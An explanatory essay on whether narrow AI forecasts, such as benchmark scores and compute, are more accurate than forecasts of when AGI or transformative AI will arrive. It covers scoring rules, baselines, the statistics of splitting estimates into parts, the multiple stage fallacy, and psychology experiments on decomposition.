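# Do Narrow AI Forecasts Outperform Forecasts of When Transformative AI Will Arrive?

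## What is compared and how forecasts are scored

AI forecasts are numerical predictions about artificial intelligence, such as the score a model will reach on a test, the revenue a company will earn, or the year in which machines will be able to do whatever people can do. Researchers collect these forecasts through surveys, paid panels, tournaments and prediction websites. They can check some within a year but may have to wait decades to check others, especially the dates people give for human-level AI.

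One survey included both kinds of forecast. In the winter of 2024–25, AI Digest, a website on AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast AI progress over the coming year. One question was about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The best model had solved 2% of them, and the median respondent expected 40% by the end of 2025. Respondents also gave a year for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of them expected it by 2030. A year later the best FrontierMath score was 40.7%, within one percentage point of the median forecast, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

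Nobody can yet score the 2030 forecast for HLMI this way. Even the passing of 2030 would not settle much, because a median of 2030 gives even odds that HLMI arrives later. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, a post by the AI Futures Project, which worked with AI Digest on the next round of the survey, says that respondents' roughly accurate benchmark forecasts "would naively indicate" that AI is roughly on track for HLMI in 2030. This inference assumes that accuracy on benchmarks carries over to forecasts of when HLMI will arrive.

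### Narrow and aggregate forecasts

A narrow forecast is a forecast of a specific quantity or event that people can check against a stated source by a stated date. Some narrow forecasts concern inputs, which drive AI progress, such as computing power, chip prices or spending. Others concern outcomes, what AI does or causes, such as benchmark scores, company revenue or hours of work assisted. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, collects both. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey's first three rounds. In those rounds, the median expert expected AI to use 7% of US electricity in 2030 (an input) and generative AI to assist in 18% of US working hours by then (an outcome).

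An aggregate forecast is a prediction of when AI as a whole will reach some broad threshold. The threshold may be HLMI, artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely AI that matches people across most cognitive work), or transformative AI (AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution). Much of the forecasting literature uses "aggregate" to mean the combined answer of many people, which is called a pooled forecast here.

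A narrow forecast can cover a longer period than a forecast of transformative AI. LEAP's electricity question runs to 2040, while Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expected in November 2026 that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

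People who ask whether narrow forecasts are "better" may mean any of three things. The simplest is whether people forecast narrow questions more accurately than broad ones. Answering that requires a record of forecasts on both kinds of questions whose outcomes are known.

Another comparison is between direct estimates of when AGI will arrive and composite models. In a direct estimate, the forecaster names a year. In a composite model, the forecaster estimates parts of the problem, such as the growth of computing power and the amount needed for AGI, and calculates the year from them. Even if the parts are easier to forecast, the calculated year isn't guaranteed to be more accurate, because errors in the parts may all shift it in the same direction and the model may leave out a part that matters.

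Being right about benchmarks and revenue may not make someone's date for AGI more reliable. Metaculus, a website where thousands of people forecast, has warned that a good record across its AI questions does not guarantee accuracy on any particular one. It says knowledge of things like hardware access may be necessary for dating AGI but not sufficient. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, who expects AGI much sooner than Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize. A crucial difference between them is how far they think benchmark scores measure progress towards AGI. Two such people could make identical benchmark forecasts, and so get identical scores, while disagreeing by decades about when AGI will arrive. Similarly, in the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later did about equally well.

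### Resolution and scoring

A forecasting question needs a rule for settling it, which forecasters call resolving it. Even questions about benchmarks need detailed rules. LEAP's question about FrontierMath gives three dates, names Epoch AI as the source, excludes the hardest group of problems (Tier 4), and provides for outside experts if Epoch AI's results stop or if models turn out to have trained on the problems. On the prediction market Manifold, *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* bars systems that submit many answers and let a grader pick the best, caps the computing cost at what a human would earn for the same work, and names Lifland as final judge.

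Those clauses became relevant on 12 June 2026, when Epoch AI released a new version of the benchmark because 42% of the problems had errors (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). In such a case, LEAP's rules call for testing models on the original problems from April 2025, while Manifold's call for switching to the new problems if they are of comparable difficulty. Two narrow questions about the same benchmark can therefore resolve on different problems, and a forecaster could lose points on either for reasons unrelated to AI.

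Once questions resolve, forecasts can be checked for calibration and bias, among other things. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of all the events someone calls 70% likely, about 70% should happen. Bias is a tendency to err in one direction. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grantmaker that had paid for a set of AI questions on Metaculus, checked for bias by finding the percentile of the pooled forecast at which each true value fell. If forecasts are unbiased, the true values should be spread evenly across the percentiles. The true values for all 69 resolved questions were spread evenly, but the forecasts had been too low on benchmarks and too high on computing power and numbers of papers. These errors cancelled out in the total, so forecasts on a mixed set of AI questions can look unbiased overall even when they are biased on particular types of question.

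The Brier score measures accuracy on yes-or-no questions. For one question it is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's score is the mean over all questions, and lower is better. Always saying 50% scores 0.25. A score on one question is weak evidence of forecasting skill. Suppose Anna gives an event 10%, Ben gives it 40%, and it happens. Anna scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and Ben scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. If they repeat those probabilities for ten similar events and only one happens, Anna averages 0.09 and Ben 0.18. The arrival of AGI is a single event, so scores on it will also be weak evidence of who forecasts well.

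A little algebra shows what the score rewards. If the true chance of an event is q, the expected Brier score of a forecast p is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is zero only when p equals q, so on average nobody gains by stating a probability other than the one they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. The second term reflects chance, which skill cannot remove. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance, so a forecaster who always states the true probability still scores about five times worse on coin tosses than on such events.

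The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is better. With natural logarithms, Anna gets −2.30 and Ben −0.92. The Brier and log scores differ most in how they treat near-certainty. If Anna had said 1%, her Brier score would have been 0.98, not much worse than 0.81, but her log score would have fallen from −2.30 to −4.61, and at 0% it would have been minus infinity.

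Many AI questions ask for a quantity, so forecasters give a probability distribution, and the log score uses the density they placed on the true value. On Metaculus, a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the whole permitted range scores zero on such a question, which Open Philanthropy treats as chance. LEAP collects 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles and scores each separately. A 25th percentile that is too high is penalized more than one that is too low by the same amount, because the true value should fall below it only a quarter of the time.

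### Baselines

A raw score is hard to interpret, partly because of the luck term in the Brier formula. Open Philanthropy found an average log score of 0.701 on its AI questions, compared with 2.17 for all resolved Metaculus questions about quantities. The AI questions may have been harder, or people may have put less effort into them, but the scores alone don't show which. It helps to compare the score with a baseline, which is a forecast that anyone could have made without skill for the same questions on the same day.

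One of two especially useful baselines for AI is "no change", which takes the latest known value as the forecast. On FrontierMath, it would have missed by 38.7 percentage points in 2025, while the median forecast in AI Digest's survey missed by 0.7. The margin was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. The median forecast was 88% and the result was 80.9%, a miss of 7.1 points. The survey at first showed a starting score of 55%, from which "no change" misses by 25.9 points. OpenAI's o3 model then raised the best score to 71.7%, which cuts that miss to 9.2 points, so people who answered late had a much more accurate baseline to beat.

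"No change" is an easy baseline to beat when a quantity keeps rising, so a harder one assumes that the recent growth rate will continue until the question resolves. It can be difficult to decide which trend to extend. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed forecasts from 2025 that had been too low, including several of his own. Progress had sped up in 2024, and because he could not tell whether the faster rate would last, he often forecast a rate between the old one and the new one. He had also thought in percentage points where ratios would have worked better, since on a logarithmic scale a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%.

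Small differences in the assumed growth rate compound quickly. The research organisation METR measures the time horizon of AI models, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Over a year, the slower rate multiplies the time horizon by about 4.5 and the faster one by 8. Either rate could be called "the trend", so a claim that forecasters beat the trend, or failed to, needs the starting point, period and scale fixed beforehand.

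Disputes about track records are often disputes about such choices. When a critic described Metaculus' accuracy on yes-or-no AI questions as "near chance", Metaculus replied that its forecasts clearly beat naive baselines and that the claim relied on a small subset of questions or a doubtful reading of the Brier score.

### Obstacles to a fair comparison

The ideal test would ask the same people narrow and aggregate questions over the same span of years and score both. Most aggregate forecasts can't be scored yet because their dates have not arrived. Narrow questions also tend to cover only the next year or two, so forecasters might do better on them only because the horizon is shorter. Open Philanthropy found no strong evidence that forecasts about two years ahead were less accurate than forecasts less than a year ahead. This is mildly reassuring, but two years is much shorter than the horizon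 of a forecast for 2050.

Definitions of the target also differ. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert on the LEAP panel dated AGI to 2050. For that forecast, AGI means a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. It counts as having arrived once over half the panel agrees that it has. The pooled forecast in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* stood at April 2030 in late 2026. Its requirements are different and include a two-hour Turing test, which Manifold's copy of the question describes as having judges who try to unmask the machine. Because both the definitions and the groups of forecasters differ, nobody can say how much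 of the twenty-year gap is disagreement about AI. Descriptions of the AI Digest survey's target, HLMI, differ as well. Epoch AI describes it as covering every task, seemingly including robotics, while the AI Futures Project describes it as covering every cognitive task. Epoch AI also warns about combining published timeline models, because the modelers do not all define the target alike.

Headline figures may also mislead. LEAP's 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. If the median answers are treated as one person's view, the unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is only 40%, and it reaches 50% in the late 2050s. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) chose 2027 as their single most likely year, and they later added a note that their medians had been somewhat later. Another LEAP question asked what share of panellists would,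 in 2030, judge progress to have been "rapid". The average answer was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone could expect 23% of the panel to say "rapid" while being nearly sure that most would not. The institute changed the wording after critics pointed this out (see the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*).

Finally, question writers need something to count, and what is easy to count may have little to do with AI progress. One set of questions in the Metaculus tournament tracked the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. Open Philanthropy objects that those machines mostly run numerical simulations, and that some of the best lack the chips AI uses. Other questions counted new papers, but the count over six months may depend more on conference dates than on growth in the field. Benchmarks measure AI progress more directly,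 but once models approach the top score on one, a question about it provides little information about the next ten years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes benchmarks as saturating and says that independent tests do not always confirm the results developers report. According to Todd, the score on FrontierMath had reached 94% by September 2026.

### What can be tested before a date arrives

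An aggregate forecast can be partly checked before the outcome is known. One way is to test whether the same person gives compatible answers to different wordings of the same question. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a respondent who expects machines to do every task by 2045 cannot consistently date the automation of every occupation to 2100. At least one of those dates must be wrong, although compatible dates can also both be wrong.

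Stability over time is harder to interpret. Good forecasters revise their forecasts when they get new evidence, but they should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If they could, they should already have made it. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that earlier forecasts were slow to take in the evidence. On the Metaculus AGI question, which Anthony (2020) opened, the pooled date was June 2033 at the end of October 2025 and April 2030 about a year later, so the expected wait shrank by about four years in one year. A single shift like this cannot show that the earlier forecasts were slow, because it might be a fair response to a surprising year.

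The most informative check is to score a forecast's intermediate steps, because these turn part of an aggregate forecast into narrow ones. A scenario that reaches superhuman AI in 2027, for example, includes particular benchmark scores and revenues in 2025 and 2026. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own scenario with events and estimated that progress on its quantitative measures was roughly 65% of the predicted pace, then about 75% in a preliminary update that July. The original figure rose to a mean of 75% and a median of 84% when they counted each prediction separately instead of grouping them by category. These grades cover only the steps that have come due, so they don't test the scenario's boldest claim, that AI would go from automating all coding to superintelligence within 2027.

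## Theory of when splitting a forecast into parts reduces error

A composite model can give a worse answer than a direct estimate, even when the forecaster knows every part better than the whole. How likely this is depends on how strongly the errors in the parts are correlated, which the forecaster can't learn by checking each part separately.

### Products of uncertain quantities

For example, a forecaster can directly estimate how many operations will be used to train the largest AI model of 2030, or multiply four estimates: the dollars spent on chips, the operations per second that a dollar buys, the seconds of training, and the share of the chips' capacity that the training uses.

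Errors in such estimates are easiest to handle as logarithms. An estimate ten times too high has an error of +1 order of magnitude, one that is twice too high has an error of about +0.3, and one that is half the true value has an error of about −0.3. Logarithms turn a product into a sum, so the error in the total is the sum of the errors in the k parts:

E = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ

The variance of a sum contains the variance of each term and the covariance of every pair. Assume that each error has standard deviation s and that any two errors have correlation r. There are k variances of s² and, counting each pair in both orders, k(k − 1) covariances of r·s². Therefore

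Var(E) = k·s² + k(k − 1)·r·s² = k·s²·[1 + (k − 1)r].

This is a special case of the general rule in JCGM (2008), an international guide to uncertainty in measurement. The table shows the results for four parts with s = 0.3, which means each part is typically off by a factor of two. The last column assumes normally distributed errors.

| Correlation r | Standard deviation of the total (orders of magnitude) | Same, as a factor | How often a "90%" interval calculated with r = 0 contains the true value |
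|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 4 | 90% |
| 0.26 | 0.80 | 6 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 9 | 70% |
| 1 | 1.20 | 16 | 59% |

Suppose the forecaster's direct estimate would have a standard deviation of 0.8. Splitting reduces error only if 0.36 × (1 + 3r) is less than 0.64, which requires r to be below about 0.26. At r = 0.5, splitting increases error, even though each part is far more certain than the direct estimate. For splitting to reduce error at that correlation, the standard deviation of each part would have to be 0.25 orders of magnitude instead of 0.3.

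Ignoring correlation also makes the forecast interval too narrow. A forecaster who assumes independence will report a 90% interval that extends by a factor of about 10 on either side of the estimate. If r is really 0.5, the interval should extend by a factor of about 36, and the narrower one will miss the true value 30% of the time.

Errors in the parts can also be negatively correlated, so that they partly offset each other. For example, if companies spend more on chips than the forecaster expected, a shortage may raise prices, so each dollar buys less computing power than expected. At r = −0.1, the standard deviation of the total falls from 0.60 to 0.50.

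Splitting the parts further can also make the total less accurate. When a forecaster goes from four parts to eight, the error in each part must fall by 29% to keep the total equally accurate if the errors are independent, and by 47% if they are correlated at r = 0.5. A finer model therefore improves on a coarser one only if the forecaster knows the small parts much better than the large ones.

A forecaster must then convert the total into a date. Suppose the total is the computing power AGI needs, and the amount available grows by half an order of magnitude a year. An error of 0.95 orders of magnitude in the total then moves the date by 1.9 years, or by 3.8 years if growth is half as fast. The growth rate is also an estimate, and because the model divides by it, the variance formula is no longer exact. JCGM recommends adding further terms when a calculation is strongly nonlinear.

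### Shared bias

The variance formula describes random errors, but a forecaster may also be biased in the same direction on every part. If each of the k logarithms is too high by b on average, their sum is too high by k·b. Independent random errors partly cancel, so their combined size typically grows only with the square root of k.

JCGM gives the example of a laboratory that checks ten 1,000-ohm resistors against the same reference resistor, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohm, and then connects them in series. If the reference is wrong, all ten values are wrong by the same amount in the same direction, so the uncertainty of the total is 1 ohm. Treating the ten errors as independent would give 0.32 ohm.

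In the four-part forecast, a modest bias in each part can outweigh the benefit of splitting. The mean squared error is the variance plus the squared bias, so if the errors are independent and each part has bias b, it is 0.36 + (4b)². An unbiased direct estimate with a standard deviation of 0.8 has a mean squared error of 0.64. The direct estimate is therefore better once b exceeds 0.13, which means overestimating each part by about 36%. Few people would notice a bias that small, because their estimates of each part are typically off by a factor of two.

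Some models divide by one of their parts, so overestimating that part lowers the result. This helps offset overestimates in the other parts if the forecaster tends to overestimate everything, but not if the forecaster is too optimistic about AI. An optimist may underestimate the computing power that AGI needs and overestimate how fast computing power will grow, and both errors make the forecast date too early.

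A wrong formula can cause similar errors. If the true quantity is the product of five factors and the model omits one equal to 3, the forecast will be too low by a factor of 3 even if the other four estimates are exact.

### How many independent questions a track record contains

The same algebra applies to the evidence for a forecaster's skill. A good average score over many questions is convincing because luck tends to even out, but it evens out slowly when the same events affect many of the questions. In a year when AI models improve unusually fast, someone who expected fast progress will beat a more cautious forecaster on nearly every benchmark, and those five or ten wins may all come from one surprise.

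The average of k errors with correlation r has variance s²·[1 + (k − 1)r]/k, while the average of n independent errors has variance s²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent questions that would carry as much information:

n = k/[1 + (k − 1)r]

Five benchmarks with r = 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5 independent questions. A hundred would count as only about 1.7, because the equivalent number of independent questions can never exceed 1/r. Even a weak correlation matters in a large set. If the 69 resolved questions in Open Philanthropy's check of Metaculus had an average correlation of 0.1 (a made-up figure), they would count as about nine.

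The formula comes from *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985), which studies a decision-maker with several sources of information. Clemen and Winkler found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on precision "tend to be remarkably low". The sources can be experts, so the result also limits the precision of a pooled forecast. Even with hundreds of people, pooling removes most of the error peculiar to each person but not the error they all share.

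Experts tend to agree. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, the psychologists Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages it would sell in a year. The average correlation between two people's forecasts was 0.60. In studies of economic modelling, the correlations ranged from 0.82 to 0.96. These figures can't be used as r in the formula because they measure agreement between forecasts, not between errors. Two perfect forecasters would agree completely without sharing any error. But Broomell and Budescu also explain why errors might be shared. They model each expert's opinion as a weighted average of the available clues plus random noise. Opinions become more alike when the clues are correlated and when experts weigh them similarly. Both conditions plausibly hold in AI forecasting, where many people look at the same few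 benchmark trends.

The formula assumes that all pairs of questions are equally correlated, which is rarely true. Two coding benchmarks probably have more in common than a coding benchmark and the price of chips. A record that covers several kinds of question is therefore worth more than an equally long record on one kind.

### Chains of probabilities

Some composite models multiply probabilities instead of quantities. They list steps that must all happen before the outcome does, and use the rule

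P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

The multiplication rule for probabilities is always true, so any error comes from the probabilities people put into it. If six steps are each given a 60% chance, the probability that all six happen is 4.7%. If the first step has a 60% chance and each later step has an 85% chance given the earlier ones, that probability is 27%.

An example shows how the probability could rise so much. Suppose AI research is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, each step has a 90% chance of success, and if it is hard, each has a 30% chance. The chance of success at any one step, considered alone, is 60%. But success at the first step is evidence that research is easy, which raises the chance of success at the second to 75%. If each step succeeds, the chances for the next four are 84%, 88%, 89% and 90%. The chance that all six succeed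 is 27%. A forecaster who answers 60% at every step ignores the evidence that earlier successes would provide.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named this kind of mistake in 2016 in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, which criticised a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver had given Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, based on six stages with about a 50% chance of passing each. Once Trump had passed four of them, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two and win the nomination, while prediction markets put his chance of winning it at 74%.

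Yudkowsky blames three errors. People estimate the probability of each stage on its own, when they should assume that all earlier stages succeeded. They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome. And they prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look unlikely. The first error is hard to correct even for people who know the rule, because imagining a surprising success changes their beliefs less than seeing one. The market's 74% corresponds to roughly 90% for one remaining stage and 80% for the other, and anyone who had proposed those numbers in advance would have sounded overconfident.

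The preference for middling numbers causes more error as the list of steps gets longer. For ten steps to have an even chance of all succeeding, their probabilities must average about 93%. A forecaster who never goes above 80% on any step will get 11% at most. This is the shared bias described earlier, in which small underestimates at each step compound.

Silver's forecast is weaker evidence against the method than it may seem, because an event with a 2% chance sometimes happens. Yudkowsky grants that a low initial probability might not have been crazy, but he criticizes the 25% chance that Silver's numbers implied after four successes.

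Yudkowsky's other example was blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that the probabilities had been conditional from the start and that no other route to revival seemed likely enough to matter. He conceded that the first version of the estimate had included so many "other" ways to fail that they added up to a 75% chance of failure, and that imagining several surprises in a row is hard. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post developed this last point using Kaufman's numbers, which implied only about a 3% chance that a body would be frozen and kept properly. If that happened, a likely explanation would be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would also make most of the later obstacles smaller.

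Kaufman still thinks the method is generally good. Businesses use it to estimate how many visitors to a website will become customers, by multiplying the share who continue at each step, and Kaufman says this works much better than guessing the final share. A company can measure each of those rates on many earlier visitors, but nobody can measure how often a civilisation that has invented AGI then makes it cheap. Another commenter reported that top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, multiplied stages "all the time". This is one person's recollection, but it fits the view of a further commenter, who complained that calling the method a "fallacy" confuses it with the mistakes people make in using it.

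It can be hard to tell whether a forecaster has properly conditioned each step's probability on the earlier steps. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) lists ten steps, including new algorithms, computing costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of a human worker, cheap robots, and no war that derails progress. The steps' probabilities range from 16% to 95% and multiply to 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but say that theirs are properly conditional. For instance, they think chip factories would expand much faster in a world on its way to AGI than they otherwise expect. Correct conditioning can also lower the result, and it reduced some of their probabilities because they think AGI would make war and strict regulation more likely.

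They add that getting above 10% seems to require probabilities that "feel unreasonably high". The ten steps would have to average 79%, compared with 58% in their estimate. A reader who shares Yudkowsky's worry will not trust that feeling, because people also find correct probabilities too high when a list is long. Multiplying the probabilities can't show whether they are correct, so someone has to defend each one.

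### Other routes to the same outcome

A chain gives the probability that every listed step happens. If the outcome can occur without one of them, the chain gives only a lower limit on the outcome's probability. Silver's sixth stage was a contested convention. Arbital's later article *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Trump never had to pass it because he had already won enough delegates.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to avoid this problem by describing their steps in general terms. They give a 40% chance to one step, that people find a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans. But a system might instead learn a skill slowly once and then be copied. If this has an even chance of working when fast learning fails, the step's probability rises from 40% to 70% and the final estimate from 0.4% to 0.7%. A single overlooked route may therefore change the estimate little, and it would take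 several to make the outcome likely.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that listing many alternative routes to an event can also make it look too likely. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. If all ten depend on the same breakthrough and succeed or fail together, the chance is still 10%.

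Forecasters can guard against omitted routes by keeping the cases in which a step fails. Let T be transformative AI by 2040 and C be continued growth in spending on AI chips until 2030. Then

P(T) = P(C) × P(T given C) + P(not C) × P(T given not C).

A forecaster who gives 50% for C, 50% for T given C, and 20% for T without C should put the overall probability of T at 35%. A simple chain multiplies only the first two numbers and gives 25%, because it leaves out the cases where T happens without C.

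This kind of split can also reduce random error, because it averages two conditional answers. If each of the three inputs has an independent error of 10 percentage points, the result has an error of 7.7 points. If the two conditional answers always have the same error, the result has an error of 10.4 points, slightly worse than a direct estimate with an error of 10. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* derives a general expression for such errors and uses it to compare split and direct estimates. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports that this kind of split improved accuracy in laboratory tests with general knowledge questions.

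### The case for splitting

Splitting lets forecasters use knowledge that applies to only one part. An engineer may know how fast chips are improving but not how much investors will spend on them, while a financial analyst may know only about the spending. Neither has a good basis for estimating the total directly. Combining their answers may also lower r, since people with different training and data are less likely to make the same mistakes than one person who estimates every part.

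Splitting a forecast into parts also exposes assumptions. Two people who forecast AGI in 2035 and 2060 can argue for a long time without finding out where they differ. If both fill in the same model, they may discover that they agree about computing power but disagree about how much of it AGI needs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers to substitute their own probabilities for this reason, and hope the list of steps will be useful to people who reject their conclusion. This helps less when people disagree about the model's structure, because they won't accept the same list of steps.

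Finally, a split forecast can show which part was wrong. When a direct estimate is wrong, the forecaster learns only that it was too high or too low. Some parts of a split forecast are narrow forecasts that resolve early, and the forecaster can replace them with the true values.

Correlation makes these early results more valuable. In the four-part example with r = 0.5, the total begins with a standard deviation of 0.95. Learning the true value of one part reduces it to 0.73. The forecaster can also use the error in that part to correct the other three. If the estimate was too low by 0.3, the best guess is that each of the others is too low by 0.15. Correcting them reduces the standard deviation further, to 0.58, well below the 0.8 of the direct estimate.

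The correction requires a good estimate of r, which is hard to get from a few resolved questions. If the errors were actually independent, a forecaster who made the same adjustment would end up with a standard deviation of 0.69, which is worse than the model's 0.60 before any part resolved.

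## Experiments on splitting estimates into parts

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested the effect of splitting by asking people for quantities whose true values the researchers already knew.

### Estimates of unfamiliar quantities

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, randomly divided 151 business students in half. One half answered questions directly, such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. The other half estimated parts of the answer, such as the population, the share of people who smoked and the number of cigarettes in a pound of tobacco, and the researchers combined these estimates. They measured error by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller, so an estimate of twice the true value and an estimate of half the true value both have an error of 2.

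On an easy question, the number of American families, both halves had median errors between factors of 1.2 and 1.4. On a harder question about tobacco, the median direct estimate was wrong by factors of 103, 18 and 9 in the three groups of classes that took part, and the median estimate from parts was wrong by factors of 2.1, 7.4 and 5.7. The hardest question asked how many postcards Philadelphia's pupils had sent in for a radio contest. Splitting reduced the median error from a factor of 831 to 148 in one group and from 351 to 185 in another, but the estimates were still too inaccurate to use. Over all the questions, splitting did worse in one of 13 comparisons and significantly better in nine.

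*Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) reports that the journal printed the number of postcards as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million, and that other researchers repeated the figure without questioning it. MacGregor and Armstrong suspected that splitting an estimate into parts helps mainly with quantities that are both very large and unfamiliar, because people have little feel for such numbers. To test this, they recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and randomly assigned them to estimate ten quantities either directly or through parts. The table gives the average error ratio for each quantity (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few extreme answers).

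| Quantity | True value | Error, direct | Error, from parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin (inches) | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US (square miles) | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
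| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting reduced the error for five of the six large quantities and increased it for three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on large quantities as roughly 20-fold, but they got this figure by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios is a more natural measure, and by that measure splitting reduced the error by a factor of about 4.7 on average for the large quantities and doubled it for the small ones. The factor of 4.7 depends heavily on three questions (area, accidents and wheat), and the differences for the other three large quantities were not statistically significant.

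Splitting failed on the question about Argentine immigrants because the parts were no easier to estimate than the total. The middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 10 both for the total, when people estimated it directly, and for each part. Multiplying the parts widened the span to a factor of about 140. Splitting also failed for *TV Guide*'s circulation, even though the number was large, because people did not estimate the parts more accurately. MacGregor and Armstrong therefore advise trying both methods on a small group first, and splitting only if it makes people's answers vary less. This test can't detect errors that everyone shares.

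Splitting also did little to reduce people's overconfidence. Those who answered directly expected 39% of their estimates to fall within 10% of the truth, but only 11% did. Those who worked through parts expected 33%, but only 9% did.

### Lists and judged probabilities

When the parts are probabilities, the list of parts can change people's answers. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they published in 1978. It used a fault tree, a diagram of the ways something can go wrong, to show why a car might fail to start. The tree had six branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

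The 93 students who saw the full tree attributed 7.8% of failures to "other". Another 29 students saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, ignition and mischief, to which the first group had attributed 39% of failures. Those failures now belonged under "other", so its share should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14%. The second group attributed most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. The battery's share, for example, was 43%, up from 26% in the first group.

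Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience made the same mistake, but to a lesser degree. Their "other" category should have risen from 6% to 44.1% but rose only to 21.5%. They moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", compared with 16% for students who saw the same shortened tree. In a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were again less biased but still did not adjust fully.

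Slovic and colleagues report that in a second experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start. Adding detail had the opposite effect. People considered a branch more important when they saw it as two separate branches, according to *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012), a reprint of the 1978 paper.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer an explanation. They propose that people judge the probability of a description, and that two descriptions of the same event can bring different amounts of evidence to mind. If s(H) is the support a person finds for a hypothesis H, and s(A) the support for its alternative A, then the judged probability of H is

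P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)].

Suppose someone finds 4 units of support for "an electrical fault" and 6 for "any other cause", and so gives the electrical fault a probability of 40%. If the description changes to "a dead battery or a bad starter", they may consider the two separately and find 3 units for each. They then give the same event a probability of 6/12, or 50%.

The gap can grow when someone judges each part separately. The alternative to a dead battery is "any other cause", which includes a bad starter. These other causes would have 9 units of support if listed in full, but the person may give the vague phrase only 7. The battery then gets 3/(3 + 7), or 30%. If the starter also gets 30%, the two parts add up to 60%, though the same person put the whole at 40%. Psychologists call such judgments subadditive, meaning that the whole gets less than the sum of its parts.

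Experiments confirmed the theory's main predictions. Listing the components of an event raised its judged probability, and listing the components of the alternative lowered it. When people judged only an event and its opposite, the two probabilities added up to about 100%. Subadditivity was stronger when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies, and it increased when the evidence was compatible with several of the parts.

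A forecaster who lists many routes to AGI can therefore overestimate their total probability, even after allowing for the dependence between them. News of a surprisingly capable model may make this worse, since it seems to support almost every route at once.

### Totals and components in economic forecasting

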